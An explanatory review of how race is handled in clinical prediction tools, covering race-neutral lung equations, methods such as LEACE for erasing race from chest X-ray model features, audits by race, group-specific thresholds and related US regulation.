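Doctors test the lungs by measuring how much air a patient can blow out, then comparing the result with the amount expected of a healthy person of the same age, sex and height. Equations from 2012 also used race, and gave a lower expected amount for Black patients. The same result could therefore count as normal for a Black patient and abnormal for a White one. In 2022, researchers introduced a race-neutral equation that averages over four racial groups and gives each equal weight.

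Removing race from lung function equations reclassified many patients. *Global, Race-Neutral Reference Equations and Pulmonary Function Test Interpretation* reports that, in a study of 8,431 people, the share of Black patients classified as having restrictive impairment, in which the lungs can't fill fully, rose from 26.8 to 37.5 percent, while the share of White patients fell from 22.6 to 18.0 percent. Chang, Burkle and colleagues (2025) studied 1,533 children in *Race-Specific and Race-Neutral Equations for Lung Function and Asthma Diagnosis*. Among Black children with asthma or its symptoms, the race-neutral equation found reduced lung function in two to four times as many as the race-specific equation did, which makes further testing more likely.

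*Adopting Global Lung Function Initiative Reference Equations Alters Pulmonary Function Testing Interpretation* reports a similar shift at another laboratory, where technicians sometimes inferred a patient's race. With a race-specific equation, the technician's guess could change the diagnosis.

More diagnoses are an improvement only if the patients are really ill. *Lung Function Trajectory Using Race-Specific vs Race-Neutral Global Lung Function Initiative Coefficients* tested this by following patients over time. Black patients whom the race-neutral equation reclassified from normal to abnormal had lung function that followed a similar course to that of Black patients classified as abnormal by both equations. White patients reclassified from abnormal to normal resembled White patients classified as normal by both. This suggests the new labels are more accurate, though the study covered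 only one hospital.

Other researchers have compared how well the equations predict symptoms, hospital visits and death, and found little difference. Adibi and Sadatsafavi show that this is a poor test of whether an equation correctly estimates healthy lung function. They tried a deliberately bad equation that set the same expected air volume for every adult, regardless of age, sex or height. It predicted death within 10 years with an AUROC of 0.787, compared with 0.640 for the race-neutral equation and 0.604 for the race-specific one. The likely reason is that lungs weaken with age, so a score that doesn't adjust for age partly measures how old someone is.

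#### What the new equation assumes

Whether breathing-test equations should include race depends on why Black Americans have lower average lung function. If the cause is pollution, dangerous work or poverty, an equation that sets a lower normal range for them treats damage as normal. If some of the difference is harmless, an equation without race will label some healthy people ill.

Adibi and Sadatsafavi calculated what the race-neutral equation implies about this. For a given age, sex and height, let E be the amount of air an equation expects. The implied share of the Black–White gap that comes from harmful exposures is

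(E_neutral − E_Black) / (E_White − E_Black),

where the old equations supply E_Black and E_White. Suppose they expect 4.0 liters from a White man and 3.5 from a Black man. If the neutral equation expects 3.81 liters from both, it treats 62 percent of the half-liter gap as damage.

In national survey data on 9,878 adults, the neutral equation implicitly attributed 62 percent of the gap for Black adults to social and environmental conditions. An earlier study by some of the same researchers had attributed only 26.3 percent to those conditions. For Asian adults, the figures were 39 and 6.6 percent. The neutral equation may therefore overcorrect, but a survey can't measure every harmful exposure over a lifetime, so the true shares could well be higher than the earlier study found. It is more certain that the equation rests on an assumption about the cause of the gap, even though it doesn't include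 race. That assumption follows from the decision to give four groups equal weight, which has no medical basis.

Whether a lung function test should adjust for race may depend on the purpose of the test. A lower score can help a Black patient get a diagnosis or disability payments, but it can also keep a Black applicant from getting a job. A 1978 American workplace rule on cotton dust required a race adjustment to prevent this kind of job discrimination. In national projections, the new equation would raise disability payments to Black veterans by about $1.1 billion a year, but it would also nearly double the share of Black workers with dust or fume exposure whose lung function could disqualify them from firefighting. Surgeons may also be less willing to remove a lung tumor if the new equation gives the patient a lower score.

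Public opinion doesn't clearly favor removal. Adibi and Sadatsafavi report that 40 percent of 994 adults surveyed in 43 countries preferred the race-specific lung equations and 28 percent preferred the race-neutral one. In a separate survey of 66 American lung specialists, 64 percent preferred the race-neutral equations and 9 percent the race-specific ones.

### When dropping race helped or harmed

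Dropping race did the most harm in the breast cancer calculator. Black women had about twice White women's rate of advanced cancer, the other inputs didn't explain the difference, and a high score led to more care. In that situation, a race-neutral model underestimates risk for the group with the greatest need. The calculator also predicted a cancer diagnosis, which is harder to get wrong than a doctor's impression, though women with poor access to care may still go undiagnosed.

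Dropping race helped when the race term had made Black patients look healthier and delayed their care, as the kidney equation did for transplants. The lung equations probably had a similar effect on diagnosis. In both cases, dropping race helps by lowering Black patients' scores, but lower scores can also hurt them when a low score rules out a drug, an operation or a job. A hospital therefore needs to know all the decisions that depend on an equation before it can judge whether to drop race from that equation.

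Removing race from the risk models hardly mattered for most people in the case of statins and the other treatments that Coots and colleagues studied, because few people had a predicted risk close enough to the treatment threshold for their treatment to change. Removing race would matter more if the treatment were scarce.

The kidney equation with cystatin C is the most encouraging example, because it dropped race without leaving Black patients' estimates too low. The cystatin C measurement supplied much of the information that race had stood in for. Where no such measurement exists, developers have to compare the model with and without race on the patients it will be used for.

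## What erasing race from images or features achieves

An image model has no race term to delete, so developers who want to keep race out of it have to try erasing it. Researchers have tried this on the images, during training and on the finished features. The methods make race harder to recover from chest X-rays, but none removes it completely, and in most tests the racial gap in errors barely changed.

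### Altering the images

One approach is to remove parts of the X-ray that a diagnosis shouldn't need. Sutariya and Petersen used software that outlines the lungs. They tried cropping the image to the rectangle that contains the lungs, and masking, which blacks out everything except the lungs and a margin around them. Because gray levels carry information about race, they also tried adjusting the contrast separately in each small tile of the image.

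Researchers trained diagnostic models on about 34,000 Boston X-rays altered in each way, then tested how well a new layer could predict race from the frozen features.

| Images | Race AUROC, Boston | Race AUROC, Stanford | Diagnostic AUROC, Boston | Diagnostic AUROC, Stanford | Racial gap in diagnostic AUROC, Stanford |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0.639 | 0.623 | 0.764 | 0.742 | 0.078 |
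| Cropped | 0.641 | 0.593 | 0.763 | 0.738 | 0.068 |
| Masked | 0.630 | 0.566 | 0.759 | 0.696 | 0.079 |
| Contrast adjusted | 0.642 | 0.624 | 0.765 | 0.738 | 0.071 |

Cropping reduced the encoding of race on the Stanford images with almost no loss of diagnostic accuracy, but not on the images from Boston, where the models were trained. Masking reduced it further at Stanford but made diagnosis there clearly worse.

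Sutariya and Petersen's results do not fully support their conclusion that cropping can reduce racial shortcut learning, because a model can encode race without using it. Masking removed the most information about race but left the racial gap unchanged. Contrast adjustment removed no information about race, yet it narrowed the gap at Stanford almost as much as cropping did. In Boston, cropping slightly widened the gap, from 0.033 to 0.035.

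The unaltered models' features also contained little information about race to remove. They predicted race with an AUROC of only 0.64, compared with almost 0.8 in Glocker and colleagues' models, perhaps partly because Sutariya and Petersen had already left out side views. And a cropped X-ray still contains plenty of information about race, since even a small part of the image can reveal it.

Wang, Kuo and colleagues (2024), in *Drop the shortcuts*, distorted chest X-rays with software that rotated each image by up to 90 degrees, slanted it, shrank it to as little as 40 percent of its size and bent it as a fisheye lens would. When they trained and tested a race classifier on distorted images, its AUROC fell from 0.95 to 0.83 for Black patients and from 0.94 to 0.71 for Asian patients. The average AUROC for ten diagnostic labels fell much less, from 0.744 to 0.724.

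Wang and colleagues report that this reduced the racial disparity in error rates by a relative 5.45 percent, from 0.055 to 0.052. Both confidence intervals run from about 0.01 to 0.10, so the change could easily be chance. They argue that a model is less likely to use race as a shortcut once race is about as hard to recognize as disease. This is reasonable, but it matters only if the model was using race in the first place. The method does have the practical advantage of not requiring anyone's recorded race.

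### Training the encoder to hide race

Adversarial training is the technique that Brown and colleagues used to make some of their models encode less about race. While an added layer, the race layer, learns to predict race from the encoder's features, the encoder learns to make it fail. If L is the average penalty for each task, the encoder minimizes

L_disease − λ · L_race,

where a larger λ pushes race out of the features more strongly.

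A weakness of adversarial training is that the encoder only learns to hide race from one particular classifier layer, so a new classifier may still detect it. Müller and Berens (2026) tested this in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, using Stanford X-rays and hiding patients' sex rather than race. After adversarial training, a separate classifier could still identify sex from the features with 69 percent accuracy, compared with 85 percent from an ordinary model's features and 50 percent by guessing.

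Another method, feature disentanglement, gives the unwanted attribute a place of its own. The encoder produces two lists of features, z₁ for disease and z₂ for race, and training minimizes

½(L_disease + L_race) + λ · D(z₁, z₂),

where D measures how much one list reveals about the other. The diagnosis then uses only z₁. In the same test on sex, the best versions of this method reduced the separate classifier's accuracy to between 50 and 54 percent.

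Both methods need the recorded race of the training patients. A hospital that had deleted race from its records couldn't use them.

### Subtracting race from finished features

Developers who use a public encoder may not want to retrain it. They can instead alter the features it produces. The best-known method is LEACE (least-squares concept erasure), which Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) introduced in *LEACE*. Let x be a patient's list of features, A the patient's recorded race and r(x) the altered list. LEACE finds the linear formula r that minimizes

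E‖r(x) − x‖², subject to Cov(r(x), A) = 0.

This method of erasing race keeps the average squared change to the features as small as possible while ensuring that no altered feature correlates with race. Belrose and colleagues prove that removing these correlations is equivalent to giving every racial group the same average features, and that a linear layer trained to predict race from the altered features does no better than one that ignores them.

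The software calculates the solution directly. It rescales the features so that they vary equally in every direction, removes the directions in which the group averages differ, and undoes the rescaling. With two groups, this removes one of the several hundred directions in a typical encoder's features. Developers need patients' race to work out the formula, but can then apply it to new patients whose race they don't know.

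LEACE's guarantee covers only linear predictors. Suppose that a feature averages zero in both groups, but is always between −1 and 1 in Group A and always either −2 or 2 in Group B. Because the averages match, LEACE leaves the feature alone, and a linear layer learns nothing about group from it. A neural network can still learn that values far from zero mean Group B, and so identify everyone's group.

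Askari and Golnari tested LEACE on Stanford X-rays of 15,000 patients. They extracted features with two public encoders, RAD-DINO (trained on chest X-rays) and BiomedCLIP (trained on biomedical images and text). They erased race, sex and age together from the features, then trained small neural networks to diagnose disease from the altered features. The underdiagnosis gaps below are in percentage points.

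| | RAD-DINO, before | RAD-DINO, after | BiomedCLIP, before | BiomedCLIP, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race AUROC, linear layer | 0.802 | 0.541 | 0.704 | 0.512 |
| Race AUROC, small neural network | 0.804 | 0.666 | 0.683 | 0.591 |
| Underdiagnosis gap, Black and White patients | 10.6 | 9.6 | 9.5 | 4.4 |
| Underdiagnosis gap, patients under 40 and those aged 60 to 80 | 13.6 | 10.1 | 16.7 | 5.4 |

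After erasure, a linear layer could recover almost no information about race, but a neural network could still recover some, roughly as the theory predicts. Diagnostic AUROC fell by only 0.01 to 0.02.

With RAD-DINO, the gap between Black and White patients barely changed. By the rough formula used earlier for combining clues, an AUROC of 0.666 corresponds to about a quarter of the signal at 0.804. If the model's use of race had caused most of the gap, removing three quarters of that signal should probably have narrowed the gap by more than one point. The test isn't conclusive, because the diagnostic networks were nonlinear and could have used the remaining signal. But the result is consistent with the earlier finding that deleting words for race from radiology reports hardly changed the gap.

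The BiomedCLIP gap fell by more than half, but the confidence interval for the change included zero, and the result averages only three runs. Even if the improvement is real, erasing race may not have caused it. Black patients in the Stanford data are younger on average, so erasing age could have narrowed the racial gap too. Askari and Golnari also included the test patients when they calculated the LEACE formula, which probably makes the erasure look more complete than it would be for new patients.

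### How erasure can shift a group's scores

The age results have a possible explanation that doesn't involve shortcuts. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that if an attribute is associated with a disease and is erased from the features of all patients, either the features lose their linear information about the disease or a linear formula can still detect the attribute among patients with the same diagnosis.

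A short calculation shows why. Suppose that a linear disease score averages m in a group's healthy patients and m + d in its sick ones, and that a share π of the group is sick. The group's average score is then m + πd. LEACE makes the averages of Groups A and B equal, which requires

m_B − m_A = −(π_B − π_A) · d.

If disease is more common in Group B, its patients must therefore get lower scores than Group A patients with the same diagnosis.

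Suppose that 10 percent of Group A and 20 percent of Group B are sick, and that d is 2 standard deviations. Before erasure, with the threshold of 1.16 from the earlier example, the model detects 80 percent of the sick patients in each group. Erasure lowers Group B's scores by 0.2 standard deviations relative to Group A's. If Group A's scores stay the same, the model still detects 80 percent of its sick patients but only 74 percent of Group B's. Erasing race has created an underdiagnosis gap that disadvantages the group with more disease.

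The shift helps a group with less disease. Young patients are healthier on average, so erasing age should raise their disease scores relative to older patients', and fewer sick young patients should be missed. More sick patients over 80 should be missed. With BiomedCLIP, the gap for patients under 40 did shrink, and the underdiagnosis rate for patients over 80, the sickest group, went from 2.7 points below the rate for patients aged 60 to 80 to 3.5 points above it. The equation applies strictly only to linear scores, so this explanation is plausible but not proven. If it is right, a narrower gap after erasure isn't good evidence that the model had been using a shortcut.

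He and colleagues measured how much erasing an attribute can weaken disease detection, using chest tubes instead of race. Doctors insert these tubes to drain air from around a collapsed lung. In 19,237 X-rays from a New Zealand hospital, 88 percent of the images with a tube showed air around a lung, compared with 11 percent of those without one. When the team used LEACE to erase information about the tube from an encoder's features, a linear model's AUROC for detecting the condition fell from 0.907 to 0.731. A neural network's AUROC fell only from 0.918 to 0.897.

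The team then tried erasing only the differences between patients with and without a tube who had the same diagnosis. The linear model's AUROC recovered to 0.865, and among patients with the same diagnosis, the tube was no easier to detect than after ordinary LEACE. Race is much less closely associated with any common chest disease than a tube is with a collapsed lung, so erasing race should lower AUROC far less. But where disease rates differ between racial groups, this narrower erasure makes more sense.

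### Why features without race need not be fair

Petersen, Ferrante and colleagues (2023), in *Are demographically invariant models and representations in medical imaging fair?*, argue that removing race from a model's features is neither necessary nor sufficient for fairness. They begin with the strictest version, in which the features Z have the same distribution in every group:

p(z | a) = p(z) for every group a.

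Since the predictions depend only on the features, they must then also have the same distribution in every group, which causes errors if disease rates differ. For example, suppose two groups have 100 patients each, with 10 sick in Group A and 20 in Group B. A model that labels 10 patients in each group positive misses at least 10 sick patients in Group B, while one that labels 20 in each group positive raises at least 10 false alarms in Group A. In general, the two groups' error rates must add up to at least the difference in their disease rates. The same loss of accuracy appeared in the earlier example, where perfect erasure pulled a high-risk patient's prediction back to the 12 percent average.

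A less strict version compares only patients with the same diagnosis, and requires p(z | y, a) = p(z | y), where y is the diagnosis. This allows disease rates to differ across groups, and the model has equal error rates across groups at every threshold. But if disease rates do differ, the predictions generally can't also be calibrated within each group. The rule also doesn't account for how severe the disease is. Suppose that most sick patients in Group A have mild disease and most in Group B have severe disease. To make the features match, the encoder has to represent some mild cases in Group A the same way as severe cases in Group B, so both get the same predicted risk.

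To make features look alike across groups that differ, an encoder may have to treat similar images differently depending on the patient's race. Race then seems absent from the features only because the encoder used race to produce them. In the score shift that He and colleagues derive, for example, patients with the same diagnosis end up with different scores because of their group.

Petersen and colleagues also consider a rule for individuals, that a prediction shouldn't change if only the patient's race were different. They think this comes closer to what people want from a fair model, but it is hard to define for images. Body build, tissue and patterns of disease all differ on average between groups, and someone would have to decide which of these to hold fixed.

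Finally, features that match at one hospital may not match at another, where the patients and images are different. Similarly, Yang and colleagues found that fairness corrections made in Boston often failed elsewhere.

The argument is convincing against requiring that nobody be able to predict race from a model's features. How much it matters in practice depends on how much the groups differ. Among women over 40 at Stanford, for instance, the "no finding" rates for Black and White women were only 2 points apart, so the unavoidable errors for that label could be as low as 2 points in total. If the recorded difference comes from doctors overlooking disease in one group, some of the "errors" may be corrections. Petersen and colleagues accept that disease rates sometimes differ only because of how a hospital collected its data.

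They also accept that it may help to discourage a model from encoding more about race than the diagnosis needs, without requiring it to encode nothing about race. Most of the methods in this section do no more than this in practice, so the mathematical objections to perfect erasure apply to them only in part.

### Forcing predictions to match

Developers can also leave the features alone and penalize the model when its predictions differ between groups. Pfohl, Foryciarz and Shah (2020), in *An Empirical Characterization of Fair Machine Learning For Clinical Risk Prediction*, tested this on hospital and insurance records. Their models predicted outcomes such as death in hospital, a long stay or readmission within 30 days. Training minimized

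L + λR,

where L is the usual penalty for wrong predictions and R measures how much the predictions differ between groups. Some versions of R compared all patients, and others compared only patients with the same outcome.

The team tried 25 combinations of database, outcome and patient attribute, with ten values of λ for each version of R. The penalty usually made predictions more alike across groups, as intended, but almost always made them less accurate within groups. For example, forcing readmission predictions to match across age groups sharply lowered AUROC for every group.

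This is strong evidence that making predictions equal across groups can make them less accurate for everyone. Before any penalty, the Stanford readmission model had an AUROC of 0.66 for Black patients and 0.71 to 0.80 for the other groups. Penalizing differences between groups gives the model no new information about Black patients, so the easiest way to reduce those differences may be to predict less accurately for everyone else. The evidence is less direct for race in images, because these were tabular records and only seven of the 25 combinations involved race. *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance* describes a known concern that such constraints often don't improve the model for any group.

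Predictions may also be harder to equalize across race than across other attributes. *Critical appraisal of fairness metrics for artificial intelligence-based clinical prediction models* describes an adversarially trained model of cardiovascular risk based on the records of more than 250,000 patients. Among patients with the same outcome, the adversarial training made predictions much more similar between men and women and between age groups, but barely changed the differences between racial groups.

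### When race is only a shortcut

The case for erasure is strongest when an attribute predicts disease in the training data but not among the patients the model will be used on. Müller and Berens created this situation by choosing Stanford X-rays so that 95 percent of the training images showed either a man with effusion or a woman without it. They tested the models on the original Stanford test set and on a set with the pattern reversed.

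| Training method | AUROC, original test set | AUROC, pattern reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.79 | 0.46 |
| Adversarial | 0.83 | 0.64 |
| Disentanglement (distance correlation) | 0.79 | 0.49 |
| Disentanglement (mutual information) | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| Rebalancing alone | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| Rebalancing and disentanglement (distance correlation) | 0.88 | 0.85 |

The ordinary model relied so heavily on sex that it did slightly worse than guessing when the pattern was reversed. The best erasure method almost eliminated the problem and also improved accuracy on the original test set. Erasure involved no tradeoff in this case because relying on sex had led the model to make errors.

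Rebalancing did nearly as well without erasing anything. It shows the model the rare combinations, women with effusion and men without it, more often during training, until sex no longer predicts the disease. It was also among the fastest methods to train, while disentanglement based on mutual information took 26 times as long on these X-rays. However, rebalancing left more information about sex in the features, which could matter if someone later used them for another purpose.

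These gains probably overstate what erasing race would achieve in ordinary hospital data. Müller and Berens generally found limited benefits across their three datasets when the artificial link was weaker, although several methods helped for effusion even when the link was moderate. Race and disease are much less closely linked in the large X-ray collections than sex and effusion were in this experiment.

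Strong links between race and disease can arise when developers combine data from several hospitals. Müller and Berens cite a widely used COVID-19 dataset in which nearly all the positive X-rays came from one source and the negative ones from others. If the hospital that supplied the sick patients in such a dataset served mostly Black patients, race would predict the disease in training and mislead the model at other hospitals. Erasing race would then be justified, but it might not be enough, because a model that can no longer use one shortcut may switch to another. Models trained on the COVID-19 data had learned to recognize the source from text markings and image borders.

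## What keeping race in the data makes possible

When race is recorded, developers can audit a finished model by comparing its errors across racial groups, use race to adjust the training or the decision thresholds, or give race to the model as an input. The first two uses don't require the model to receive race as an input. All three need different data and affect patients differently, though people debating "using race" in medicine often treat them as one choice.

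| Use of recorded race | Whose race the developers need | Does a new patient's result depend on their recorded race? |
|---|---|---|
| Auditing errors | Test patients | No |
| Adjusting the training | Training patients | No |
| Separate thresholds | Test patients and every new patient | Yes, the decision does |
| Race as an input | Training patients and every new patient | Yes, the score does |

### Auditing a model that never receives race

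Researchers can audit a model by race even if the model never receives race as an input. None of the 117 chest X-ray models that Lotfinia and colleagues tested did. The researchers found the unequal false alarms described earlier only because they could match the models' finished predictions to the hospitals' race records.

Few published studies include an audit like this. Walston, Takita and colleagues (2026), in *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI*, reviewed 545 studies that tested 252 commercial radiology products. Only 45 reported the racial makeup of the patients, and only 8 gave both the number of patients and the results for each racial group. Newer studies were not significantly more likely to report results by race.

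Other fields of medicine have similar gaps. *Multi-Year Analysis of Demographic Reporting in Ophthalmology Artificial Intelligence Studies* found that 96 of 268 studies of AI for eye care reported race, ethnicity or ancestry. The share fell from 46 percent in 2020 to 35 percent in 2023. According to HMP Global Learning Network, a review of 24 dementia-related AI devices authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) found no information about the training or test data for 12 of them.

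A good overall result says little about a small group. If a model has an overall sensitivity S, and a group makes up a share x of the sick patients, the group's sensitivity could be as low as

1 − (1 − S)/x.

Suppose 100 patients are sick, 14 of them are Asian, and the model detects 84. All 14 Asian patients could be among the 16 it missed. A real product is unlikely to do this badly, but an overall sensitivity of 84 percent doesn't rule it out. For a group that makes up 47 percent of the sick patients, the lowest possible sensitivity is 66 percent.

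A useful audit also needs enough sick patients in each group. Walston and colleagues calculate that a study needs about 139 sick patients per group to measure a sensitivity of about 90 percent to within 5 percentage points. If 10 percent of patients have the disease and a racial group makes up 14 percent of the study, the study needs about 10,000 patients.

Even a large audit can't show why errors are unequal. Hardt and colleagues prove this with two imaginary scores for predicting who will repay a loan. One score adjusts people's ratings using a stand-in for race, such as the language they speak at home. The other depends only on a direct cause of repayment, such as income, which happens to differ between racial groups. They choose the numbers so that race, score and outcome are related in the same way in both cases. Any test that uses only these three facts therefore gives the same result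 for both scores, though many people would call only the first one unfair. An audit of a diagnostic model has the same limit, so finding the cause takes experiments like those in earlier sections.

### Missing, broad and guessed categories

Of the six public chest X-ray collections that Lotfinia and colleagues used, only the Boston and Stanford ones record race, so most of what researchers know about racial gaps in chest X-ray models comes from two American hospitals. Their test sets together included 10,972 White patients but only 552 Hispanic ones. A patient's recorded race can also differ between admissions, so for Boston patients the researchers had to use the one recorded most often.

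Recorded race categories can be too broad to show that a tool performs worse for some groups. In *Coarse race data conceals disparities in clinical risk score performance* (2023), Movva, Shanmugam and colleagues tested five risk scores on 418,000 emergency visits to a Boston hospital. Patients there could choose a broad category such as "Asian" or a narrower one such as "Asian - Chinese", which gave the researchers 26 groups to compare. On several measures, performance varied more among the five Asian groups than among the broad Asian, Black, White and Hispanic categories. The team also trained models to predict three outcomes, including hospital admission. For every outcome, each broad category contained at least one smaller group whose false positive rate differed significantly from the category's overall rate.

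The models also did worse for Brazilian patients, whom the hospital counts as White, than for White patients overall. This gap may partly reflect a rarer outcome among Brazilian patients, because the measure used, the area under the precision-recall curve, falls when an outcome is rarer. More detailed categories would help reveal such gaps, but only about a fifth of the patients gave that detail, and it is harder to find enough sick patients in smaller groups.

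If nobody recorded race, an auditor can try to guess it. A common American method combines the patient's surname with the racial makeup of the neighborhood to give a probability for each of six groups. Wastvedt, Snoke and colleagues (2024), in *De-Biasing the Bias*, study what such guesses do to an audit. Instead of assigning each patient to one group, the auditor counts the patient partly in every group. If πᵢ is the probability that patient i belongs to a group, the estimated share of sick patients whom the model missed in that group is

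(sum of πᵢ over the sick patients it missed) / (sum of πᵢ over all sick patients).

The guesses are good for the four largest groups (AUROCs of 0.93 to 0.95), but poor for multiracial people (0.77) and little better than chance for American Indians and Alaska Natives (0.61).

Wrong guesses about patients' race can hide a real gap in a model's performance. Suppose Groups A and B have 100 sick patients each, and a model detects 80 in Group A and 60 in Group B. An auditor mislabels a random fifth of each group as the other. The patients labeled A are then 80 from Group A and 20 from Group B, and the model detected 64 + 12 = 76 of them. Of those labeled B, it detected 48 + 16 = 64. The measured gap shrinks from 20 percentage points to 12, and a larger sample wouldn't correct the error.

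Guessing race can also exaggerate a gap if the auditor's mistakes correlate with the model's. Wastvedt and colleagues tested this on 100,000 records from a study of osteoporosis in older women. False positive rates differed between racial groups, and the differences remained if the mistakes in guessing race were unrelated to the model's errors. In the worst case the team considered, with large and perfectly correlated mistakes, the plausible ranges for all four groups overlapped, so the audit could no longer show a difference. The team thinks unrelated mistakes are more realistic for osteoporosis, because an unusual surname has little to do with bone disease.

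An auditor could instead use a model that infers race from the X-rays, with an AUROC as high as 0.99. But the race classifier and the diagnostic model would depend on the same pixels, so an unusual image could mislead both, which is when guesses about race do the most harm.

### Choosing a threshold for each group

If a model ranks patients about equally well in every group but misses more disease in one of them, developers can give that group a lower threshold. Hardt and colleagues worked out how to choose such thresholds without retraining the model. For a set of test patients, the developers need only each patient's score R, race A and true outcome Y. They calculate the sensitivity and false positive rate in each group at every possible threshold. A rule that Hardt and colleagues call equal opportunity then sets a threshold tₐ for each group a so that

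P(R > tₐ | Y = 1, A = a) = s,

where the sensitivity s is the same for every group. The developers choose the value of s that makes the total cost of errors lowest.

A stricter rule, equalized odds, also requires equal false positive rates. If the model is better at telling sick from healthy patients in one group, there may be no pair of fixed thresholds, one for each group, that meets this rule. Meeting it then requires using two thresholds within a group and randomly classifying patients whose scores fall between them. Randomness can only make predictions worse, so this brings predictions for the better-served group down to the level of the other group's.

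Hardt and colleagues measured the cost of these rules on 301,536 American credit scores from 2003. They assumed that a lender makes money on a loan if the borrower has at least an 82 percent chance of not defaulting.

| Rule | What it makes equal across racial groups | Share of the maximum profit |
|---|---|---|
| Most profitable thresholds | The risk of default at the threshold | 100% |
| One threshold for everyone | The score needed for a loan | 99.3% |
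| Equal opportunity | The share of good borrowers who get a loan | 92.8% |
| Equalized odds | The shares of good and of bad borrowers who get a loan | 80.2% |
| Demographic parity | The share of all people who get a loan | 69.8% |

The most profitable rule also uses a separate threshold for each race, because the same score went with different default rates in different groups. Separate thresholds can therefore be used purely to maximize profit, as well as to equalize errors.

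#### When equal scores don't mean equal risk

Separate thresholds treat patients with equal scores differently. Whether that is unfair depends on what the scores mean.

In the earlier bell-curve example, every score in Group B was 0.5 lower, so thresholds of 1.16 for Group A and 0.66 for Group B gave the two groups the same error rates. With these thresholds, a patient who scores 0.9 is positive in Group B and negative in Group A. If 10 percent of each group is sick, that patient's risk is about 20 percent in Group B and 8 percent in Group A. The risk at each group's threshold is about 13 percent, so the hospital applies the same risk cutoff to both groups, which it would not do with a shared score threshold.

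In the example of dense and faint shadows, by contrast, a faint shadow meant a 20 percent risk in both groups, yet the ideal model detected 80 percent of the sick patients in Group A and 50 percent in Group B. To reach 80 percent in Group B, the hospital would have to call a random 60 percent of that group's 800 faint-shadow patients positive. This would find 96 more sick patients but cause 384 more false alarms, increasing Group B's false positive rate from 6 to 62 percent. Group A patients with the same shadow and the same risk would still be called healthy.

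Equalized odds would prevent that many false alarms, but the model would miss more sick patients in Group A. If both groups had a false positive rate of 20 percent, the model could detect at most 57.5 percent of the sick patients in Group B, so its sensitivity in Group A would have to fall from 80 percent to the same level.

A hospital can tell which of these situations it is in by checking calibration within each racial group, which again requires recorded race. This check also requires reliable diagnoses, because patients whose disease doctors missed will be recorded as not having it.

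Hardt and colleagues argue that equal error rates shift the burden of uncertainty from the disadvantaged group to the decision maker, who then has a reason to collect better data. This makes sense for a lender, who loses money on bad loans. In medicine, much of the burden would fall on healthy members of the group the hospital is trying to help, who would undergo unnecessary scans and biopsies.

### Removing race and putting it back

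In *FairREAD*, Gao, Hao and Zhou (2024) combined all these uses of race except auditing alone. They first trained an encoder to hide race, sex and age, using methods like those in the previous section. They then gave the recorded values back to the model, where a small network uses them to rescale the image features. Finally, they chose a separate threshold for each group. This is meant to let the model use the relationship between race and risk without relying on unknown traces of race in the pixels.

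The system was tested on Stanford X-rays for four findings, with patients divided into eight groups by race (White or not), sex and age (under 60 or not). The gap in error rates is the largest difference between any two groups. The ordinary model also had a separate threshold for each group, so the table shows the added effect of hiding the information and then returning it.

| Average over four findings | Ordinary model | FairREAD |
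|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.819 | 0.839 |
| Accuracy | 0.744 | 0.736 |
| Largest gap in AUROC | 0.096 | 0.076 |
| Largest gap in error rates | 0.168 | 0.129 |

The system ranked patients better and had smaller gaps in error rates, but it was slightly less accurate. The gap fell from 0.176 to 0.113 for an enlarged heart and hardly changed for effusion (0.079 to 0.077). The advantage also held when the team tested the models for these two findings on Boston X-rays, where the gap for effusion fell from 0.304 to 0.166.

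These results are promising but probably overstate how well the method works. Gao and colleagues selected the training images so that disease rates differed more between groups than they do in the full collection, which makes information about the groups more useful and makes a model more likely to rely on shortcuts. The eight groups also combine race with sex and age, so the results can't show how much of the improvement concerns race. The researchers used only two racial categories because some groups were very small. Their selected data contained 31 samples from Native American patients, 4 of them in the test set.

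The same FairREAD model had a gap of 0.377 with a threshold of 0.5 for everyone and 0.129 with separate thresholds. But 0.5 was a poor choice for these data, because the model then classified almost everyone as healthy. A well-chosen shared threshold would have been a fairer comparison, and the study doesn't include one.

### When adding a group makes predictions worse

Adding race to a model can improve its predictions overall while making them worse for some patients. In the colorectal cancer calculators that Khor and colleagues tested, for instance, adding race slightly lowered net benefit for both Black and White patients.

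Suriyakumar, Ghassemi and Ustun (2022), in *When Personalization Harms Performance*, propose two conditions that a model should meet before it uses a group attribute such as race, sex or age. Let R_g(h) be the error of model h in group g. If h₀ is the best model without the attribute and h_g is the model with it, using the correct group, the conditions are

R_g(h_g) ≤ R_g(h₀) and R_g(h_g) ≤ R_g(h_g′) for every other group g′.

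The first means no group would do better if the model ignored the attribute, and the second means no group would do better if its members claimed to belong to another. A model that fails either one gives some patients a reason to withhold or misstate the information it uses.

In one example, adding sex and age group to a screening model for sleep apnea reduced the overall error from 20.4 to 19.4 percent.

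| Group | Patients | Error without sex and age | Error with sex and age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women under 30 | 48 | 38.1% | 26.8% |
| Men under 30 | 49 | 23.9% | 26.7% |
| Women 30 to 60 | 304 | 30.3% | 29.1% |
| Men 30 to 60 | 447 | 15.4% | 15.2% |
| Women over 60 | 123 | 19.3% | 21.9% |
| Men over 60 | 181 | 11.0% | 8.2% |

The model made more errors for young men and older women. The increases are small, equivalent to about one more error among the men and three more among the women, but Suriyakumar and colleagues report that they also appear on test data.

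This can happen because training lowers the total error, and a simple model may do that by making more errors for one group. Suppose that young men and older women are all sick, while young women and older men are all healthy. A formula that adds points for being young and points for being female can detect both sick groups, but young women get both sets of points, so they are also classified as sick. In Suriyakumar and colleagues' version, with 101 patients, adding age and sex cuts the number of errors from 50 to 24, but all 24 are for young women whom the model without age and sex had classified correctly.

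Suriyakumar and colleagues' example involves sex and age, but the same problem could occur with race and sex, or race and age. A more flexible model can avoid it if each combination has enough patients. A simpler remedy is to train a second model without the attribute and use that model for any group that does better with it. Checking for the problem requires only the second model and a record of each test patient's group. Developers who add race to a model should check routinely, because the theoretical result that more information can't hurt applies only to an ideal model.

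### What the rules require

In the United States, Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bars racial discrimination in health programs that receive federal money. In 2024, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) issued a regulation, 45 CFR 92.210, that applies this ban to "patient care decision support tools". Crowell & Moring's *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions to Use of Automated and Non-Automated Patient Care* explains that the term covers paper flowcharts as well as software.

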